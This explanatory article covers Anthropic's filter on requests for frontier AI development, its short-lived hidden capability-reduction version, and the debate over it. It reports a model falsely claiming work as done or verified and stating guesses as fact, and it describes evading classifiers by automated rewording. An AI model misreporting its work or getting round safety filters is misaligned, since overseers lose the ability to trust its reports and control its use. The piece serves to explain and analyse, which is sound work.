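# Filtering prompts that ask AI models to help with AI self-improvement, and how such filters are evaded

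## What counts as a request for self-improvement, and what is a prompt filter?

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to written requests. Many companies that sell access to such models use a prompt filter, a component that checks each request before or while the model answers it and determines whether to let it through. Familiar filters detect requests about biological weapons or hacking. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a filter for work on building frontier models, which are among the most capable models.

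That filter is part of a wider debate about recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The term covers very different activities, and the filter targets only some of them.

### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer attaches a file of code in a chat application and types "make this kernel run faster". A kernel here is a small program that carries out one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, on an accelerator, the kind of chip used to train AI models.

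The application first assembles everything the model will read: the typed sentence, the attached file, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions. An input filter then examines all of this text, of which the typed sentence may be the smallest part. Most modern filters are safety classifiers, models trained to score text for a prohibited kind of content. If the score passes a set threshold, the system stops the request there. Anthropic warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for users of its Claude Fable models, that the checks also cover memory, search results, files and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

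If the bundle passes, it goes to the main model, which writes its answer a piece at a time. An output filter can score the text as it appears. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* covers classifiers that stop an answer partway through. A request that passed the input filter can therefore still be blocked after the model starts answering.

After a block, the service either refuses or falls back, handing the request to a less capable model. A program that calls Claude directly receives an ordinary response with a field that marks it as a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a second field identifies the policy area, if there is one, as "cyber", "bio" or, for the filter on frontier development, "frontier_llm". The program's developer can have another model take the request instead. The chat applications switch models by default and show a notice naming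 the model that answered. So the engineer with the slow kernel may well still get a faster one, but from a weaker model. The flagged message stays in the conversation, though, so if the engineer switches back to the stronger model, the filter may block the next turn too.

The main model can also decline on its own. Developers use refusal training to make a model turn down certain requests, and this behaviour is stored in the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. A filter is separate from those parameters. Anthropic distinguishes the two in its guide to fallback billing, where a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both reach the developer labelled "refusal", and the category field shows which classifier acted. Because the filter is separate, a company can add, loosen or remove it without retraining the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the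 same parameters, according to their joint system card, Anthropic's published document on their abilities and risks. Fable is open to the public and has additional safeguards, while Mythos goes to vetted partners. The separation also affects evasion, because the filter can still block someone who has talked the main model out of a refusal.

### Three things that people call self-improvement

**An agent that rewrites its own scaffold.** A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, programmers wrap it in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Because the scaffold is ordinary code and language models can write code, an agent can rewrite its own scaffold.

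Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave an early demonstration. They started with a short "improver", a program that asks a language model for several better versions of some other program, scores each one and returns the best. Then they ran the improver on its own source code. If *L* is the language model and *û* the average score that an improver achieves on a set of practice tasks, each round follows the rule

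*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*),

so that last round's improver takes itself as the program to be improved. With GPT-4, average performance rose over one to three rounds. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell. The team took an improver that had evolved on one kind of puzzle and tried it on five others: on a standard logic problem it scored 75.1%, against 21.2% for the original, while on a problem about assigning facilities to places it gained under two points. These were small algorithmic tasks, and GPT-4 itself never changed, which is why Zelikman and colleagues deny that the method is full recursive self-improvement.

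*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the idea to practical programming. Its agent could open and edit files and run commands. In each round, the best agent so far looked through an archive of its predecessors and their scores, picked an improvement and programmed it. The improvements included better tools for editing files and navigating a codebase. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 and raised the agent's success rate from 17% to a best of 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair. Progress was uneven (one late version fell back to 27%), and with only 50 tasks chance can shift a score by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of that size. On mathematics and science questions, where the underlying models already did well, the agent improved little. Here too, the models' parameters stayed fixed.

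Both experiments are awkward for a filter because the requests are so plain. The prompts in the Self-Taught Optimizer ask for a better version of some code, as measured by a scoring function. When the improver works on itself, the prompt contains a template with blanks where the practice task would go, not the task itself.

**A model can help to train its successor**, as happens inside AI companies. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to the company's own figures, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The agents write code, run experiments and troubleshoot, but rarely do high-level planning. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of model research and development, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report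 in the Los Angeles Times. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision.

It is harder to say how much this speeds up progress. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy for this kind of activity and find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research. They also find no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, and no systematic reporting on how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas an AI produced. A filter on a public product need not hinder any of this work, because the company that runs the filter also decides what its own researchers may use.

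An engineer at another company might ask Claude to help design a rival frontier model. This doesn't change Claude, and the new model isn't descended from it. Yet this is the case Anthropic's filter targets, since its documentation defines the "frontier_llm" category as help with the development of competing AI models. The term "self-improvement" fits here only if the "self" is AI as a whole, with one company's model speeding up the development of another's.

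The three activities can overlap. A researcher at a rival company might ask Claude to tidy an agent's scaffold, then use that agent to run training experiments the same afternoon. The researcher has then moved from rewriting a scaffold to building a competing model, without typing anything that marks the change.

### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Most of the disagreement over the term "recursive self-improvement" is about how much of the work AI must do without people before the term applies. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions going back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The phrase itself first appears in the collection in a 2007 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it for an AI built to understand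 and modify itself. Both men had in mind a machine that does all the work itself. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in a June 2026 quotation in the collection, allows for both a "maximalist" version, in which a system is smart enough to design its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity.

Other commentators draw much the same distinction between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths produce more iron. This is common in the history of technology, and AI has had it for years. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of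 its successor without people. Sarma and colleagues found nothing that amounts to this. Much of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has "begun" arises because one side means weak recursion and the other means strong. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records the same split. Some observers see researchers' use of AI tools as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as something more mundane.

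A stricter test asks what exactly gets improved. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, separate three layers of a learning system: the policy *h*, which is how it carries out its tasks; the inductive bias *B*, which is the set of choices that govern how it learns; and the update function *U*, which is the procedure for revising those choices. One cycle runs

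*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*B*ₜ; *h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

where *A* is the learning process, *E* new experience and *F* feedback on how earlier attempts went. Only a system that revises *U*, and then uses the revised *U* in later cycles, counts as recursively self-improving.

Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. If the agent adds "run the tests first" to its own instructions, it has changed *h*. If it changes the rule for choosing which past examples to train on, so that missed tests come up more often, it has changed *B*. If it replaces the procedure that produces such rules, for example by searching over several candidates instead of making one direct adjustment, and keeps using the new procedure, it has changed *U*.

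On this test, the Self-Taught Optimizer arguably comes closer to recursive self-improvement than a company whose staff use coding assistants all day, because its improver revises itself and the revised version makes the next revision. Zelikman and colleagues did not count their own work as recursive self-improvement because they held that the model itself must change. The disagreement is only about which part of the system has to improve, not about the experiment.

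A scale can make these yes-or-no questions a matter of degree. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a September 2026 preprint that grades systems from Level 1, where people lead development, to Level 5. Systems higher on the scale can improve the way they improve. Peter Bentley of University College London told the outlet that AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense", because a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Kayla Blomquist of Oxford concluded from the preprint that if responsibility passes gradually from people to AI, there may never be an obvious last model that people built.

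These definitions are of little use for filtering prompts. The weak one would cover nearly all programming help for AI researchers, and the strong one would cover hardly any of today's customer requests. Anthropic has instead published a list of engineering tasks.

### Five sample requests

The system card names pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure (the software that spreads one training run over many machines) and accelerator design. The help page for Fable adds kernels for "certain non-standard chips". In Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company mentions kernels for certain accelerators and says that the filter should leave the vast majority of ordinary AI development and research alone. Measured against that scope, five requests run from harmless to clearly targeted:

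1. *"Rewrite my coding agent's instructions so that it runs the tests before it submits anything."* This is self-improvement of the scaffold kind, and thousands of programmers do it to get their work done. It falls outside the published scope.
2. *"Write a script to fine-tune a small open-weight model on our customer emails."* Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The request involves real training code, but at a scale far below the frontier.
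3. *"Help me reproduce this interpretability paper."* Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. The aim is usually understanding or safety, though the work may call for running and modifying a large model, with code that resembles a developer's own.
4. *"Make this training kernel run faster."* Whether the request is in scope depends on the chip. What it is worth depends on how many chips will run the result, because a gain of a few per cent matters little on one machine and a great deal on a large cluster.
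5. *"Design a pretraining pipeline for a frontier model."* Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic names this task outright.

A deployed filter might order the middle three differently. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that benign machine learning work can trigger the "frontier_llm" category.

The fourth request shows the difficulty best. A student with a single rented chip and an engineer at a large laboratory can send the same sentence with the same forty lines of code, and the text doesn't show which of them is doing homework and which is doing the work the filter is meant to catch. The fifth request can wrongly suggest that the sender is building a large model, since a lecturer preparing a class on how companies do this might type it word for word and train nothing. Few working engineers would send it in that form.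 They would ask separately how to remove duplicate documents from a collection, restart a job after a machine fails, and fix a slow network connection, all of which are routine questions in other kinds of computing.

Context can supply some of the missing information. The classifiers also score attached files and earlier messages, so a configuration file for several thousand accelerators may show the scale that the typed sentence leaves out. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it also considers "a range of account trust signals", which are evidence about who is asking. But users decide which files to attach, and they may not write down their purpose anywhere. Anthropic advises people who want to return to the stronger model after a switch to edit the earlier message before retrying, which it says "often helps", even though the person and the project are the same.

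## Which AI companies block such requests, and how has that changed?

Anthropic's filter on frontier LLM development (its term for work such as building pretraining pipelines) is the clearest case of a developer blocking these requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to have the model answer flagged requests less well, without users knowing, instead of blocking them. The company dropped the secrecy a day later but kept the restriction, and it has since applied the filter to two newer models.

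### The hidden version of June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The launch post described safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's output to copy its abilities). If one of these classifiers flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The post left out a fourth safeguard, on frontier LLM development. Readers found it on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

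This safeguard involved no notice and no switch to another model, as the blogger mkotlikov pointed out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. Fable would write the answer itself while Anthropic reduced its ability for that request. The original card named three ways of doing so:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model reads, for example by adding an instruction that the user can't see.
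- **A steering vector** is a list of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal activity while it runs. It pushes the output in a chosen direction, in this case towards less useful work.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. A company can switch the extra set on for flagged requests and off for everything else.

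If the engineer with the slow kernel had sent that request on June 9 and the classifier had flagged it, the engineer would have received code that looked like an ordinary attempt. If the code ran no faster, the engineer couldn't have told whether the problem was hard or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It was especially worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but terms do little to stop people willing to break them, so Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier.

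Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The traffic figure is an average over all users, most of whom never write training code, so the share could be far higher for a team that builds training infrastructure all day. Users also couldn't check the estimate against their own experience, because the safeguard didn't show them when it was applied.

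### The backlash and the reversal

Objections spread on social media within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also criticized the policy, as did at least one former employee, Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's effort to build an AI scientist. He complained that researchers working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get a worse model for the AI part of their work.

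These complaints objected to both the restriction and its concealment, though some critics separated the two. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but within Anthropic's power to impose. It calls only the hidden safeguard "damaging".

Anthropic changed its approach on June 10. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", starting that week, and that programs calling the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

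*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, explained the trade-off Anthropic had made between a visible filter and a hidden one. Someone who sees a notice after every blocked request can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible filter has to withstand repeated attempts, and one that can takes time to build. A hidden filter gives no such signal, although a careful engineer could still compare Fable's answers with another model's. Anthropic said that it could target a hidden filter more narrowly and so launch quickly, with very few false positives (permitted requests flagged by mistake).

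By this reasoning, notifying users would lead to more mistaken blocks, and Anthropic's spokesperson warned Goldman that false positives might rise while the company refined its classifiers. People who wanted the whole restriction removed got only part of what they had asked for. Willison welcomed the end of the invisible version but added that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

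### How the visible version works

Anthropic published a revised system card on June 11. According to its new section 1.5, this filter now works like the others. The applications visibly switch to the most recent Opus model, while the Messages API, which other companies' programs use to call Claude, refuses by default and gives a reason. In some other Claude interfaces, the switch is automatic and the user can't turn it off.

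The API's default matters most for automated work. Suppose a developer leaves a Fable-based agent running overnight to tune a training system. If the filter flags a request and the developer hasn't set up a fallback, the agent gets an empty reply marked as a refusal. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that monitoring tools that look for errors will miss this reply, because it technically counts as a success. An agent that delegates work to helper agents needs a fallback for each of them, because the setting doesn't carry over.

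If the developer has turned on Anthropic's own fallback service, one flag can also affect later requests. The service records which model took over, and for about an hour it can send further requests in that conversation straight to that model without trying Fable again. This avoids repeated refusals, but a single flagged file can move much of a working session to the weaker model, including questions that the filter would have let through.

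The benchmark results in the system card give a rough idea of how much capability a user loses when a request falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, which also tests programming on real projects, they scored 29.3% and 13.4%. Neither test measures the work that the filter targets, so the loss on a pretraining pipeline could be larger or smaller. The user still gets a capable assistant and knows which model it is.

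Users who think the filter has made a mistake can now report it, whereas the earlier, hidden version gave them no visible decision to appeal. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces a ClaudeDevs thread that lists three ways to report a mistake: a feedback command in Claude Code, the company's programming tool; a thumbs-down in the chat applications; and an appeal form for API requests.

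Anthropic also made a smaller edit to the card's section on the risk that a misaligned Claude, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, might undermine research at other AI companies. It removed a footnote on the alignment of models that ran the hidden safeguard, as no longer relevant. The safeguard had mattered to that section because outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model that secretly does poor work for a rival developer was designed to do so.

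### Model welfare and the first version

Anthropic studies model welfare, the question of whether its models might have experiences or preferences that deserve moral consideration. In section 7.6 of the revised card, the company still describes the original safeguard as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports two concerns that it tracked during development.

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures of reasoning, and copies of the model running with them showed apparent distress. Anthropic then measured this by looking for outward signs and by using probes, which are tools that check a model's internal activity for patterns associated with a given emotion. By these measures, the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguard.

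The other concern was that the safeguard might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models its internal documents on the safeguards and interviewed them, both automatically and manually. Mythos 5, which shares its parameters with Fable 5, raised several objections. Anthropic reports that it had resolved the main ones by launch, and that Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still expressed some concerns about it.

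This evidence is thin. Section 7.6 reports neither scores nor the number of interviews, so outsiders can't judge how large the effects were. The interviews also rely on a model's self-reports, and Anthropic notes elsewhere in the card that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked its interviewers not to take such reports at face value. Whatever one thinks about model welfare, the reasoning failures suggest that it is hard to make a model a little worse at one subject without disrupting the way it reasons. A filter that passes the request to another model avoids this problem because it leaves the first model unchanged.

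### The filter on later Claude models

Anthropic has not put the filter on every model since. It says that it matches safeguards to what each model can do, and the result is a patchwork:

| Model | Filter on frontier LLM development? | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, as announced on June 9 | Yes, hidden | Fable answers with reduced ability |
| Fable 5, after the change | Yes, visible | Applications switch to an Opus model; the API refuses unless the developer has set a fallback |
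| Opus 5 | No | Does not apply |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes, visible | As for Fable 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes, visible | Applications switch to Opus 5; the API refuses unless the developer has set a fallback |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Not specified in the refusal documentation | Not specified |

For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic still lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that may fall back. Its examples omit pretraining pipelines, which the system card named. Both lists only give examples, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped filtering requests about pretraining.

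Opus 5 has no such filter. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has one similar to Fable's, and its flagged requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's help page for the two models. In June, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as better than Opus 4.8 across the board, and anyone can choose Opus 5 from the start. The filter therefore keeps outsiders some distance behind Anthropic's best public model, but the level of help available to them rises as the fallback models improve.

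It is less clear whether Anthropic's smaller models block such requests. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 both have safety classifiers that can decline requests, but Anthropic's refusal documentation does not specify which categories apply to which model. There is some indirect evidence on Sonnet 5.5. In its Transparency Hub, a site with summaries of each model, Anthropic (2026) reports that it gave Sonnet 5.5 the same biology safeguards as Opus 5, not the broader ones on Opus 5.5. If the company drew the same line for AI development, Sonnet 5.5 would have no filter on it, despite scoring nearly as high as Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's general index of capability (167.93 versus 169.12). However, the index combines many tests, so models with similar totals may differ on the engineering tasks that the filter covers.

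Anthropic has also started charging customers for some blocked requests. In the June edition of its developer documentation, Anthropic didn't charge for a refusal that arrived before the model had written anything, or count it towards the customer's request limit. By September, it charged for such refusals in the "frontier_llm" category and counted them towards the limit. It charges for them as it does for any other request, so the charge grows with the amount of text submitted, such as an attached codebase.

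Anthropic says it introduced the charge to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who submits thousands of rewordings to find one that passes now pays for each one the filter blocks. Researchers also pay when the filter flags a harmless question by mistake. Anthropic defends the charge by saying it measures few false positives in the categories it charges for, but the documentation doesn't include the false-positive rates.

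### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are company policies for measuring dangerous abilities and choosing precautions. Under these policies, both companies track how well their models can do AI research. A company that measures this ability does not necessarily filter requests that draw on it. It can respond to a high measurement by guarding the model's parameters more closely against theft, or by restricting how its own staff and agents use the model, and neither step limits what a customer may ask.

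Anthropic's record shows only a loose connection between measuring whether models can automate AI research and filtering requests for help with it. The company has a threshold for models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that include AI. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short. Despite extensive use inside the company, the model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran its own tests and reached a consistent conclusion. Opus 5.5 didn't cross the threshold either, according to Anthropic's summary.

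Yet Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 both have the filter. Anthropic introduced it because of a separate worry that Claude would speed up rival developers, which a model can do long before it can replace a research team. The frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are therefore weak evidence of whether those companies filter such requests. A company may track its models' research ability without restricting what customers ask, or it may block such requests for commercial reasons that aren't in its safety framework.

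Anthropic's practice can't be used to infer what xAI or Meta does. When any company releases an open-weight model, users can run it on their own machines, where the company's filter can't block such requests.

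## What are the arguments for and against blocking them?

Someone can accept that Anthropic withholds its best model's help from people building frontier models but object to it doing so in secret, so the restriction and the secrecy need separate arguments.

### Anthropic's case, premise by premise

Anthropic gives its reasons in one paragraph of the Fable system card and refers readers to section 6.1 of an earlier document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

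1. Capable models speed up AI development.
2. Some developers who would use that help lack safeguards to match the models they would build.
3. Contract terms won't stop the developers most willing to break them.
4. The world is safer if those developers move more slowly.

The claim with the best evidence is that models speed up development. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Fable 5, made the training run about 70 times faster on average. Anthropic equates any speed-up above four times with four to eight hours of human effort. In a kernel optimisation test, the model's best speed-up was about 431 times, and Anthropic equates 300 times with 40 hours of effort.

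These are small problems with a clear score. Ordinary research rarely has a clear score, and the gains there are smaller. Anthropic reports a meaningful speed-up of its own work, but mostly in engineering, not research judgement. The company also reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, but the company still estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two.

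Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures, citing competition. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the testing organisation METR, drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. That claim concerned what Anthropic's models might do in any field, not customers who build rival models. Still, the review's criticism that Anthropic did too little to justify its reassurance gives little reason to think the company exaggerates the danger.

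A filter that passes flagged requests to a weaker model withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. Opus 4.8, which took over flagged requests in June, averaged a speed-up of about 33 times on the test with the small language model, less than half of Mythos 5's. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough, so a user who kept asking it for more improvements might close some of the gap.

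Anthropic's claim that other developers lack matching safeguards is a judgement, and it hedges the claim by writing that they might build similarly risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Neither passage compares Anthropic's safeguards with anyone else's. The claim is more plausible for developers that release open-weight models, since they can't filter what people do with them, than for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have safety policies of the same general kind as Anthropic's. Yet the card describes a single rule for everyone. For biology, Anthropic is setting up a trusted-access programme that will give vetted users the full abilities of Mythos 5, but the passage on frontier development mentions no such route for developers that can show their safeguards are good.

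A contract generally restrains only people who mean to keep it. Anthropic wrote in February that it expected some other frontier developers to use Claude Opus 4.6, which is some evidence that its customers include rivals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after Fable's launch, adds that engineers all over the field use Claude Code, so Anthropic can hardly tell which sessions serve a competitor.

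The essay also quotes the consumer terms, whose ban on competing products extends to training any machine learning model. Read literally, that would forbid fine-tuning a small open-weight model on a shop's customer emails, which the filter should allow. The filter therefore enforces only a small part of the terms. People willing to break a contract will presumably also try to evade a filter, so this premise supports filtering only if the filter can stop them.

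The least secure premise is that slowing other developers makes the world safer. In section 6.1, Anthropic doesn't claim to know this. It writes that faster development could raise the risk in three ways, by leaving less time:

- to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous;
- to try out safety practices before AI becomes very capable;
- for the wider world to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it.

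But Anthropic also gives reasons why faster development could lower the risk. It could keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Advanced AI would be more likely to arrive while developers still use something like today's methods, which Anthropic thinks tend to avoid the kinds of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. It would also be more likely to arrive before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could speed up even more. Anthropic concludes that it isn't obvious whether faster development would raise or lower the risk overall.

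A defender of the filter could argue more narrowly that the overall pace matters less than who sets it. Helping a careless developer catch up could then be harmful even if faster progress in general is not. This fits the reason Anthropic gave after the backlash. According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, the company said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in frontier chips and language models. But that doesn't justify blocking an American university or start-up, and if a lead by democracies does lower the risk, slowing American developers could raise it.

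Section 6.1 is also an odd source for this policy because it describes different routes. Rivals might train on Claude's output, learn from leaks or from studying the models, or benefit from the investment and chip supply that Anthropic's success attracts. The section doesn't mention customers who use Claude to write training code, though the worry can reasonably extend to them. The filter also does nothing about the investment that a successful product like Fable draws into the industry.

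Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic also argues that the filter partly protects against the risk that a misaligned Claude could undermine research at another frontier developer, because the filter gives such developers less reason to use Fable for serious AI research. This argument doesn't depend on how good the other developer's safeguards are.

### Safety measure or market protection?

Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that the hidden safeguard looked far more like a way to protect Anthropic's market position than a safety measure. His main evidence was that Anthropic used visible filters in other fields and hid the safeguard only in the field where it competes. He wrote that he would have found the policy easier to support if all the safeguards had taken the same form. Anthropic gave this suspicion some support by calling the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in the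 heading of section 7.6 of the system card.

The restriction can be defended even if most of this is true. A company doesn't need a safety reason to refuse to help build its competitors' products. A commercial motive also doesn't make the safety argument false, because one rule can serve both purposes. But the motive should affect how much weight readers give Anthropic's word, because two of the four premises are Anthropic's own judgements, and it profits if everyone accepts them.

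The safety and competitive motives are hard to separate. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that society benefits from its being among the leading developers. A leading company can make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and policymakers are more likely to believe its warnings. By that reasoning, almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead contributes to safety. The company adds that it doesn't want to preserve its position regardless of the consequences.

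The way to test whether Anthropic blocks these prompts for safety or for profit is to look for policies on which the two goals conflict. One is an exemption for rivals with strong safeguards, which would make Anthropic lose sales or market share without weakening its stated safety case. Another is a limit on Anthropic's own use of its best model for frontier research, which Jeremy Howard proposed as an alternative in a post reproduced by Willison.

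### Who gets to do AI research?

Will Brown, who leads research at the start-up Prime Intellect, said that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to Futurism. Other researchers told WIRED that the policy could have left only a handful of leading laboratories able to do advanced work.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* ties this worry about concentrated power to dependence on a few companies for powerful AI. It argues that the policy shows what this dependence is like, because a small group at one company decided overnight to put a normal use of its product in the same class as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The policy could also increase the dependence, because if Fable really speeds up AI research, everyone without it falls further behind.

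This objection and Anthropic's case both assume that Fable gives AI researchers substantial help. The more Fable helps them, the more the filter slows careless developers and widens Anthropic's lead. Evidence that models are getting better at AI research therefore strengthens both sides and can't settle the dispute.

Blocking these prompts would also hurt some researchers more than others. OpenAI's researchers have their own frontier models, so losing Claude's help would affect them relatively little. An academic group or a start-up that builds open models has no such substitute, although it is less likely to be training frontier models. How much these groups lose depends on how well the classifier distinguishes their work from a large laboratory's.

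Anthropic's defenders can reply that nobody lost anything they had before. Opus 4.8 remained available to everyone, and the realistic alternative to a restricted Fable may have been no public Fable. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts* said the release was disappointing compared with a normal one, but better than nothing. This defense is good for the first months, but it gets weaker if AI research comes to depend on models that outsiders can't use for it, because outsiders will then compare what they have with what the leading laboratories have, not with last year's product.

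Lambert and Anthropic also disagree about whether the danger lies in concentrating powerful AI or in spreading it. Lambert argues that people outside the leading companies help keep AI safe by spreading and understanding it, and that a technology this powerful will never settle under one private company's control. He wants models that people can trust, modify and control. Anthropic mainly fears that more developers will have systems as risky as its own but with weaker protection. People who fear a careless newcomer more than an unchecked leader will tend to favour the filter, but Anthropic's documents contain no estimate for comparing the two risks.

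### Safety research and an unclear boundary

Dean Ball argued that the policy undermined Anthropic's own aims because it hindered researchers who wanted to collaborate on AI safety. Researchers trying to make models safer may change what they learn in pretraining, train them further afterwards or study their inner workings, all of which can require the same code as an attempt to build a better model. *Thoughts* reports on conversations with friends in the field. Practically none of them could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable. Understanding AI describes a related fear that academics would be unable to benchmark the model properly because they might be measuring a weakened version.

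Anthropic can point out that the filter is narrow, and because the filter is now visible, researchers can try a request and see whether it goes through. The filter still does some harm if it blocks safety work by mistake. Anthropic fears fast progress partly because it leaves too little time to study models that are capable but not yet dangerous, and a filter that slows this research outside the company reduces how much of it gets done in that time.

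The published examples don't make clear how much the filter covers. None of those in the system card mentions inference, which means running a trained model, though faster inference is valuable to anyone who sells a frontier model. SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm, complained in a post quoted by Futurism that Fable was filtering its work on inference. But the complaint may concern a different filter. Before Anthropic changed the policy, the safeguard on frontier development gave users no notice, so a block that the firm could see would have come from another filter, such as the one for cybersecurity. If so, a specialist firm couldn't tell which rule had blocked its work.

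Vagueness alone isn't a strong argument against the policy. Biology filters have the same problem, since a lesson about a virus and a plan to spread one share much of their vocabulary. But almost no one may lawfully make a biological weapon, while several companies openly sell frontier models. The line between AI requests to block and requests to allow therefore depends more on scale and on who is asking, and a request like the one about the slow kernel includes neither.

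### Should the user know?

Anthropic hid the first safeguard so that attackers couldn't use its notices to find a wording that passed. Automated attacks make this a serious worry because they can try variants of a prompt, using each result to choose the next. *Thoughts* cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that defeated Anthropic's classifiers this way.

If the model instead answers slightly worse, the program has to judge the quality of each answer. That is manageable for a kernel, because anyone can time the code, but a flaw in the design of a pretraining pipeline might not show up until somebody has paid for a training run.

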